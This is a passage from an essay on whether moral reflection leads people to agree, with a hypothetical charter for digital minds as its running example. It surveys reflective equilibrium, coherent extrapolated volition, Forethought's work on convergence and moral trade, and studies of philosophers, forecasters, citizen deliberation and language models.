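4. They revise whichever belief they trust less. They might give up their judgement about programs, or narrow the principle to beings that can also make long-term plans.
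5. They try more cases and keep revising until nothing conflicts.

In reflective equilibrium, any belief can be revised, unlike in reasoning from fixed axioms. In an influential 1979 paper, the philosopher Norman Daniels developed a "wide" version in which people's beliefs must also fit with background theories, such as those about what a person is or how societies work. In the charter example, a scientific theory about which machines can suffer might force the members to change a principle that had fit all their judgements. Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium.

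Richard Brandt and other critics objected that prejudices can also be coherent, and that making them more consistent with each other does not make them any truer. For example, Aristotle's acceptance of slavery fitted his belief that some people are slaves by nature.

Coherence can strengthen whatever credibility our starting judgements have, but it can't create any. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no moral question start out equally likely, and three independent judgements all favour "yes". If each judgement is right 60% of the time, the chance that "yes" is correct rises to 77%. If each is right 50% of the time, the chance stays at 50%, and if prejudice makes each right only 40% of the time, it falls to 23%. If all three judgements come from the same upbringing, they aren't independent and should count as one.

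Daniels thought the wide version could answer much of this objection, because background theories give people grounds for revising even judgements that fit together well. If the members learned that hardly anyone except shipowners thinks it is acceptable to own programs that suffer, they would have reason to trust that judgement less. Background theories work well against an isolated prejudice, but less well against one that comes with its own supporting theories, as Aristotle's did. Defenders of the method can also point out that everyone has to start from some moral judgements, and that critics rely on their own when they call Aristotle prejudiced.

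### Ideal advisers

Ideal-adviser theories define what is good for a person as what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. These theories are attractive because they explain how people can be mistaken about what is good for them even if there are no independent facts about value. For example, a member who supports the charter only because he wrongly believes that programs can't suffer is making a mistake by his own standards.

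David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that any single adviser could do this job. To compare a monk's life with a merchant's, the adviser has to know what living each one is like, and a description may not be enough. If she lives one life after the other, her memories of the first will affect her experience of the second. Someone who has lived in a great city can't find out how village life feels to a person who has known nothing else. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end, but she would have verdicts reached by very different standards.

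Rosati added that an adviser needs some personality, which will influence what she notices and values. If she has to change enormously to understand every possible life, the original person may have little reason to take her advice. This could be a serious problem for the charter, because some settlers might copy themselves or share memories, and no one adviser could easily know what it is like to be each kind of mind. But the members don't always need to know this much detail, since an adviser can know that a life of constant agony is bad without having lived every alternative.

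### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. He wanted to decide what goal people should give a superintelligent AI if they could do so reliably. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. He proposed that the AI work out what everyone would want under several conditions and act on the wishes that agreed.

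| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| People know more. | Fred chooses box B. |
| They think faster. | They find the simpler plan that another week's thought would have led them to prefer. |
| They are more like the people they wish they were. | If Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that he would disown, the AI ignores that wish. |
| They have grown up further together. | The AI predicts how people would influence one another, instead of treating each as if they had lived alone. |
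| Their wishes converge. | If humanity's course depends on choices that people have yet to make, the AI leaves those choices open. |
| Their wishes cohere. | A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people may offset a weak, confused preference held by 60%. |
| They approve of the method. | The AI considers only the desires people would want it to consider, and may rewrite the method or replace itself. |

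Yudkowsky also defined three reasons to distrust a prediction of what people would want. "Spread" means the prediction could easily have come out differently, "muddle" means the wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to people as they are now. These problems should weaken an instruction to act much more than a warning to stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far more advanced future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should fail safely and visibly.

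By the time he finished the paper, he no longer thought the AI's first instructions had to include the rules about how much agreement each action requires, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

The proposal allows for disagreement, and Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that everyone would discover a single grand theory of what matters. If people mostly disagreed, the AI would do very little, which is much safer than imposing one group's values but might leave most of the stars unused. The proposal also avoids the question of whether the answers would be correct, because Yudkowsky would call the answer he would give under the proposal's conditions the right one.

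The programmers would still have to define extrapolation before the AI could start. Yudkowsky hoped that a satisfactory first definition could be used to find a better one. But he acknowledged that different first definitions might lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standards, or to much the same one.

### Many idealised selves

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no neutral way to choose such a definition. He considers the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. To show the difficulty, he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. This being thinks that creating a field of happy puppies instead would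 be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious or gone badly astray.

To decide, Carlsmith would need to know which methods of idealising a person can be trusted. He could use the same method for everyone, such as giving them all the facts. But even with more facts, someone who values both freedom and happiness for their own sake may not know which to give up when they conflict. Adding requirements such as empathy or a calm mood requires further value judgements.

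People could instead use whatever method they currently prefer. But many have no settled preference, and this option would treat their current choice of method as infallible while leaving everything else they believe open to question.

They could also ask which method their idealised selves would prefer, but that is circular, since they would first need a method to find those selves. Approval from an idealised self is also too easy to get. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing.

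Carlsmith thinks people can still learn from idealised selves who disagree. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats, for example, so he can reject that without deciding which version to trust. This limited agreement might be enough for the charter body to rule out the worst charters. But to choose among the rest, the members may eventually have to decide what they value, which Carlsmith thinks no amount of investigation can settle.

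### The order of the arguments

The same person using the same method may also reach different conclusions depending on which argument she hears first. For example, a delegate deciding whether to give digital minds votes might favor it if she first hears about their suffering, but oppose it if she first hears that they could copy themselves and dominate elections.

The delegate who hears about suffering first comes to see equal votes as a basic right. When she later learns about copying, she treats it as a practical problem and proposes limits on how often digital minds may copy themselves. The delegate who hears about copying first comes to see a stable electorate as the foundation of free government. When he later learns about suffering, he proposes strict welfare laws but no votes. Both delegates end up with coherent, stable views after hearing every argument.

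The order in which people hear arguments can affect their conclusions even if they don't stay committed to the first one. Suppose a delegate's support for equal votes starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The favourable argument moves it halfway to 100, and the opposing argument moves it halfway to 0. If she hears the favourable argument first, her support rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If she hears it second, her support falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5, so in this example the later argument has more effect on where she ends up.

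If she treated the arguments as evidence of fixed strength, their order wouldn't matter. An argument that triples the odds and another that halves them together multiply the odds by one and a half, whichever comes first. The members can try to reason like this about facts, such as how often digital minds will copy themselves. It is much harder with values, because how strong an argument seems often depends on what a person already cares about. Psychologists have also found order effects in people's moral judgements.

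### Would most people aim at the right thing?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely people are to reach a near-best future if, as they argued in their essay on eutopia, only a few futures qualify. Such a future could still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers deliberately design them.

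In the most hopeful possibility, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence), most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and would be strongly motivated to pursue it. They would want to do whatever is best, even if it wasn't what they had expected. Someone who helps the poor has this motive only if she does so because she thinks it is best and would do something else if she learned that it wasn't. A person without this motive, who would help the poor regardless, may do just as much good. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of reaching the right view and acting on it.

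Forethought thinks the agreement we see today gives little reason to expect reflection to converge on good answers. People with very different values all want health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who wants as much pleasure as possible and a person who wants everyone's preferences satisfied may want to build very different societies. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under pressure from the US government, its president reported a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

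People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move much further apart as they do more. Two walkers who set out from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would leave people about ten times as far apart. The model illustrates their concern but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that nothing draws people towards any particular view, and anyone who expects convergence will reject that assumption.

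The decline of slavery and the spread of democracy may be weaker evidence than they seem, because people who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Those values may have spread because certain countries won wars, or because they suit an industrial economy, and neither cause will necessarily keep favouring better values. There have also been moral setbacks, such as factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Much past progress also came from victims who protested on their own behalf, but digital minds may not do this if their makers design them never to complain.

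Superintelligent advisers could correct many errors of fact and reasoning, and might resolve a lot of disagreements. But people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians often do, or refuse to follow advice that seems alien to them.

Forethought doubts that greater wealth would make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, partly because of how billionaires behave. Together, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. These figures are rough, and since billionaires reinvest most of their income, giving may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. Some selfish desires, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival, also have no natural limit. Patient altruists might gradually gain influence by saving more than other people,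 but so might patient egoists and fanatics.

### Whether morality is objective

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against WAM-convergence is that it looks doubtful both if there are objective moral truths and if there aren't. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true no matter what anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this.

If realism is true, people have something to converge on, but they may find the truth too strange to act on. Philosophers called internalists think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people who suspect that an inquiry's conclusion will require sacrifices may decide not to finish it. Externalists think someone can accept a moral claim without being motivated by it at all. On that view, a society could discover what is right and ignore it. Many people agree that they should give more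 to charity but still don't.

If anti-realism is true, people may be more willing to act on their conclusions, since those conclusions come from their own values, but they are less likely to agree with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism. In its more sophisticated forms, what is good depends on what someone would prefer after reflecting in their own chosen way. Ethics has many "free parameters", questions that people could settle differently without making any factual or logical mistake. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best and which sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too vague to lead people to the same precise answers.

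This second half of the argument depends on the earlier claim that small differences can destroy most of a future's value. People with easygoing views could disagree about many details and still be happy with the result. The first half supports separating the study of a question from the decision whether to act on the answer, because the charter body could find the right answer and still vote against it.

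Moorhouse and MacAskill also question the common belief that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. If the target is so small, shared human nature won't be enough to make people converge. Convergence would need another cause, such as one moral view having much better arguments, and that would probably influence aliens and AI systems too. They therefore think it more likely that either almost no one would converge or many kinds of minds would.

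Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mainly as though broad convergence is possible, even though seeking power to promote one's own values might seem best if no one converges. Without convergence, someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and spends a lifetime increasing it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future, by their own standards, by about a millionth of the maximum. Now suppose there is broad convergence, an 80% chance of survival, and an expected value of 10% of the maximum if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a dedicated person can do better than that.

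This is a better reason for not seizing power than for letting reflection decide everything. A member who is sure that freedom matters most, and who would still believe it after careful thought, could lose something important by handing the decision to an inquiry that doesn't reliably tend towards the truth.

### Moral trade

Even if most people never reach the correct view, a minority might, and it could then bargain for some of what it wants. Forethought considers this the most likely route to a near-best future. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, provided its members would use most of their resources to do good.

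Toby Ord called this kind of bargaining "moral trade" in a 2015 paper. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world is better. On a larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians settle all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Some groups could use the same resources, for example by creating a society that is both very happy and very wise. The parties to a moral trade are real people with something to offer, unlike those in Bostrom's moral parliament. AI systems could help them find deals and enforce contracts.

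Trade is less useful when several groups value every extra galaxy as much as the last. A total utilitarian and a man who wants a statue of himself on every planet both want as many galaxies as possible, so neither can satisfy the other without giving up many galaxies. If the correct view also values resources this way, much depends on how large a share its supporters control before bargaining starts. Forethought guesses that people with altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among those who value resources in this roughly linear way as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, so would one in a hundred of this group. If these altruists all held the correct view, had an average share of resources and could make no beneficial trades, they might secure about 1% of the possible value.

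The distribution of power also matters. If one person in a thousand holds the correct view, a ruling group of ten picked at random has only about a 1% chance of including anyone who does. This partly offsets MacAskill's argument that a single decision-maker might have a better chance of getting everything right at once. But in a large electorate, a majority might ban something that a minority values very highly.

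### Threats

People can also use bargaining to extort resources from one another. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless he gives her what she wants. Trade benefits both sides, but here Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never been involved, whether or not he gives in.

Forethought gives an example of how much harm even a few threats could do. Suppose people devote 1% of all resources to carrying out the worst possible threats and the other 99% to good things. If good and bad things have equal weight, this reduces the future's value only from 100% to 98%. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the 1% slightly outweighs the 99%, and the future is worse than nothing.

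Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future on different moral views.

| If the correct view says that ... | With some threats carried out | Without such threats |
|---|---|---|
| value has an upper limit, and bad things offset good ones without outweighing them heavily | Likely | Likely |
| value has an upper limit, and bad things weigh very heavily | Unlikely | Much more likely |
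| value has an upper limit, and good and bad are counted separately | Unlikely | Much more likely |
| value has no upper limit, and bad things don't weigh especially heavily | Uncertain | Doubtful, unless different views can share resources |
| value has no upper limit, and bad things weigh very heavily | Unlikely | Doubtful, unless different views can share resources |

People with the correct values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if no one ever carries out a threat. Most legal systems already prohibit some kinds of extortion, but it may be hard to define every harmful threat in a way that all groups accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem in depth. There is little public research on it, partly because people worry that discussing threats will encourage them.

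### How much value to expect

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he says partial convergence and trade are enough to put the figure comfortably above 1%, at least if we set aside the risk of futures with enormous suffering.

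These figures are averages. An expected value of 5% could mean a one-in-twenty chance of an excellent future and almost nothing otherwise, or a future certain to reach only 5% of its potential. They are also personal estimates rather than results from a testable model. Setting aside enormous suffering is an important qualification, because people who carry out threats could cause it.

### What reflection can do without agreement

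Even if people never converge, careful thought can help them avoid mistakes by their own standards. *For A Deep Reflection* compares this to beauty. Someone who wants to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think carefully about how to do it, even if beauty isn't objective. Suppose thirty members of the charter body support the ownership of programs only because they believe programs can't suffer. If a study shows that some can, those members have a reason to change their votes, even if nobody has settled whether morality is objective.

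The history of moral errors also provides some support. Forethought is right that people today will tend to favour modern values, but we don't always need modern values to identify past mistakes. Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the abilities of enslaved people, and few would have accepted slavery for themselves. They could have discovered these problems by checking the facts and applying their own principles consistently. This shows that reflection can correct some errors, though not that people would agree once they had corrected them all.

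Others share Popper's preference for improving society from its current state rather than pursuing one ideal future. Forethought compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. In the alternative view, society is already sailing through better and worse parts of the sea, and people should improve the ship and head for better water nearby. This approach is appealing because Forethought expects most attempts to reach the island to fail.

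In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus points out that pursuing an ideal society can conflict with making gradual improvements, because the nearest improvement may take a society further from its ideal. He also thinks people understand societies similar to their own much better than distant ideals. Moorhouse is sympathetic to some of these concerns and doesn't believe people must pursue the best future regardless of the sacrifices. He hopes that aiming for a great future and making gradual improvements will usually involve similar actions, such as preventing a small group from taking all the power.

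The charter body could make gradual improvements without agreeing on an ultimate goal. Members who disagree about almost everything else might all vote to remove a clause that lets settlers own programs that suffer. But this approach depends on being able to make more improvements later, so anyone who favours it has a strong reason to reject a charter that nobody can amend.

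## What experiments and surveys show about convergence

No study has tested Deep Reflection. A proper test would need at least two societies that start with different values and each examine everything that might overturn their plans, plus some way to tell whether either had reached the right answer. Researchers have instead simulated reflection on computers, surveyed and tested philosophers, and organised discussions between people who disagree. Each study covers a small part of what the charter body would have to do, and most of the discussions lasted no more than a few months.

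### Simulated reflectors

Philosophers usually describe reflective equilibrium too loosely for anyone to check whether it leads people to agree. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into rules that a computer can follow. The simulated agent has a set of commitments (the sentences it accepts) and a theory (a set of principles). Both come from a fixed pool of sentences, some of which imply or contradict others.

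Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score with three weighted parts. "Account" is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. "Systematicity" is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. "Faithfulness" is how much of the agent's initial commitments remains. The agent picks the theory that scores best with its present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and the number of combinations is finite.

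In one example, the agent starts with five judgements. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth. Another implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles can't both be true, so the agent adopts one and gives up the two judgements that don't fit. Both outcomes score equally well, and a random choice along the way determines which one it reaches. The same agent, starting from the same judgements, can therefore end up with either of two opposed views.

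Beisbart and colleagues then ran the example with 500 random starting points. The agent reached the best available score in 95% of the runs, and in about 71% it also reached a full equilibrium, where the theory implies every commitment and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, the share that did both fell to about 57%. The method is more conservative when faithfulness gets a lot of weight than when it gets little, which bears on an old complaint that the method is too conservative.

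None of the three parts measures truth, so a coherent set of prejudices can still score well.

Later simulations with the same model used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences. For each set, they paired two agents with different, randomly chosen starting positions. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium. The two agents reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, or 27%.

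A weaker test of convergence than identical views is whether two agents could combine all their commitments without contradiction. Only 7% of pairs could do this before reflecting, and 31% could afterwards. But 17% of the pairs that began with compatible views ended with incompatible ones. This happened when any theory that covered both agents' commitments was unattractively complicated, so each agent chose a simpler theory, and the simpler theories conflicted.

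Another set of runs tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each of thirty sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different ones. But in all thirty sets, each of the seven sentences was true in at least one equilibrium and false in another. If the charter body were like this, reflection would reduce hundreds of positions to a couple of dozen, but thoughtful members would still disagree about every clause.

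The sentences in these simulations had no content, and the agents never spoke to each other. Their random starting points were probably further apart than those of real people, which would make agreement look harder than it is. But the figures leave out nearly half of the 26,000 runs in the first set, which never reached a full equilibrium, and a real inquiry would involve far more than seven sentences. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) have since tested the model further, along with several variants, in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*.

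*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports less hopeful results from a different model. The agents in this model consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the tolerance. The model guarantees that every agent reaches an equilibrium of its own.

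Ten agents went through this process separately. When they started with different rules, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule helped, but they still diverged, especially when they had intuitions about more of the cases. They converged well only if they also considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in the same way, agreed on which features mattered most and had the same number of intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have all this in common. They suspect that when a community does agree, its members have influenced one another.

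Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than agents who usually changed their central case. But some of the agents who changed their tolerance kept tightening it until the rule excluded every case, including the central one, so a group could agree perfectly by accepting nothing.

The two models are hard to compare. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted only exact matches among ten agents, which are rarer than the compatible views between two agents that the other model counted. Their agents also have no preference for simple theories, and that preference seems to produce much of the agreement in the other model. If the same is true of people, the charter body's members will agree more when they all prefer simple theories, though the simplest theory of what digital minds are owed could still be wrong.

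### What philosophers agree on

If reflection alone led people to agree, we would expect professional philosophers to agree. In October 2020, the organisers of an online survey invited 7,685 of them, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer at least fifty questions, and 1,785 did.

Respondents could choose more than one ethical theory. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% towards deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Most (62%) leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26% leaned against it.

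They agreed more about some particular cases. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible, and 63% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, while 13% would not. They were much more divided about food, with 48% saying it was permissible to eat meat, 27% allowing only products such as milk and eggs, and 18% allowing neither.

A charter for digital settlers would have to take a position on two of the questions. About 37% of those who saw the question thought some future AI systems would be conscious. On mind uploading, 25% thought a person would survive having their mind uploaded to a computer, and 49% thought the person would die.

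The organisers had run a smaller survey in 2009, with 931 philosophers and thirty questions. They compared its results with answers from similar departments in 2020. The largest shift was 7.5 percentage points, on a technical question about claims to knowledge. Among people who took part both times, most shifts were below two points. The largest shift in this group was 5.9 points towards not diverting the trolley, and support for consequentialism fell by four points.

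These are net changes, so the figures would stay the same if fifty people gave up consequentialism and fifty others adopted it. The 2020 respondents also included a higher proportion of men, and of specialists in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, than the group invited. Even so, eleven years of ordinary professional debate brought no clear movement towards a single ethical theory. The organisers said it wasn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they didn't claim that the majority view among philosophers is a guide to it.

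### The effect of order and wording

Stable opinions in a survey may still depend on how the question is asked. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

Three years later, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for anything that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about a runaway boxcar that was going to kill five people. In the "Switch" case, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other case, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path, or by using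 a lever to drop a person there. Participants rated each act from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad.

The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, and how they would respond if the case were slightly different or described differently. These participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for everyone else.

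People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, or slightly good, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, or slightly bad. The order also affected how many people gave both acts the same rating, which was 45% when pushing the hiker came first but only 24% when Switch came first.

The researchers found no evidence that philosophers were less affected than other people, even those philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said their opinions had been stable before the experiment. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference could be due to chance.

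Asking people to reflect made them more likely to distinguish between the two cases. In the reflection group, 39% rated the cases equally, compared with 54% in the other group. But their judgements were no less dependent on the order of the cases.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two programmes to deal with a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. The first would save 200 for certain, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some read the same options described by how many people would die. In this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described by the number saved, and 79% did when they were described by the number who would die. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

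Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention that these answers might be defensible if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than it looks. But experts on this kind of problem, who presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, showed the same effect.

A minute and a half alone with a questionnaire is very little reflection, and the participants had no opponents to point out inconsistencies. The order of the cases also affected their general principles less than their verdicts on cases. In the 2012 experiment, the order had changed how many philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. The later experiment didn't find this effect, with 59% endorsing the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. The results give the charter body good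 reason not to assume that a panel of ethicists will be unaffected by the order of its agenda.

### People who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the study of conditional trees, gave people much longer to persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer of 2022. In the tournament, 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters made predictions and worked in teams. The groups still disagreed at the end. The median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%.

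The Institute then tried a more intensive approach, an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI, all specialists, and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups read material from each side, talked, and looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

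*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports that, by the end of the study, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to the best short-term question found in the study would close only about a twentieth of the gap, on average. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement couldn't come from a lack of information or of contact with the other side, since the participants had had plenty of both. Rosenberg (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

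The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So part of the dispute was about timing. A body that asked its members only about this century would have missed how much they agreed about the longer term.

Twenty-two people is a very small sample, and the Institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Eight weeks of argument might do more for people with milder views. But disputes over irreversible choices tend to attract people who disagree strongly, so the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a few months of good discussion to settle one.

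According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up on some of the tournament's forecasts found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to results that AI systems went on to achieve, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given them about 25%.

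The tournament's AI forecasts therefore show what people expected in 2022 but are a poor guide to what will happen next. The agreement between the groups was also misleading, because both wrongly expected slow progress. The worried group may still be wrong about catastrophe, since a person could misjudge the speed of AI and still be right that humanity will survive it. The near-term results give the sceptics a reason to reconsider, but the groups' main disagreement can't be fully settled before 2100.

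### Ordinary citizens

Members of the public often change their minds more readily than these forecasters did. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in moderated small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again.

In September 2019, one of these polls, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) compared the participants with a control group that stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less. For example, the share of Republicans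 who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%.

It is less clear how long such changes last. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. Fishkin and his colleagues attributed this mainly to a lasting increase in political engagement. People can stay more engaged and still return to some of their old opinions.

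Discussion can also increase disagreement between groups. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie described an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Participants from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples only with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group agreed more with one another afterwards, while the gap between the two cities grew.

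The two events differed in many ways, including the briefing papers and moderators in Texas, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. But the most obvious difference is who took part. If the charter body sent its shipowners to one committee and its advocates for digital minds to another, each committee might return a unanimous report and be less likely to compromise.

### Help from AI

Supporters of a short reflection hope that AI will make all this faster. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on AI as a mediator, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts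 how each member would rank them. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system writes a new version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and often moved towards a shared position after the discussion. A virtual assembly with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results. But the system doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that programs can't suffer, it could help them write an excellent statement based on that mistake. The study also dealt with current political questions, on which people already had opinions and could follow the arguments, whereas most of the charter's questions would be much less familiar.

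AI systems could also do the reflecting. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and more capable models had more similar preferences. The researchers suspected that this convergence came from similar training data. Some of the shared preferences were hard to defend, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country.

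A second experiment casts doubt on how stable such views are. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) found that several models had a stronger bias towards doing nothing than human participants did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

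The models in both experiments are out of date, and newer ones may be steadier. Neither study was designed to test whether a model's moral views settle after long reflection, or whether separate models would then agree.

### Agreement and correctness

These studies differ in whether people's views came closer together, and in whether anyone could check the answers.

| Evidence | Did views come closer? | Could anyone check the answers? |
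|---|---|---|
| Simulated pairs of agents | Somewhat | No |
| Philosophers, 2009 to 2020 | Hardly at all | No |
| Philosophers who saw cases in different orders | Reflection didn't reduce the effect of order | Only for consistency |
| Forecasters on AI risk | Not for this century | Yes, for short-term questions |
| America in One Room | Yes | Not on questions of value |
| Like-minded groups in Colorado | Within each city, but not between them | Not on questions of value |
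| Groups using the Habermas Machine | Yes | No |

Citizens in mixed groups changed their opinions most, and people who had already thought about the subject for years changed theirs least. Citizens may have had more to learn, and people may also find it easier to change an opinion they have never had to defend in public. If learning drives the changes, members of the charter body will probably change their opinions quickly at first and then settle. If people resist change because they have taken a public position, the body should let its members deliberate before anyone has to declare a vote.

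When researchers could check the answers, discussion sometimes brought people closer to the truth. In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. Once one member saw the solution, the others could follow the proof.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and judged nearly all of them true.

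Both experiments used questions whose answers can be demonstrated. None of the studies measured whether people's views on questions of value became more accurate.

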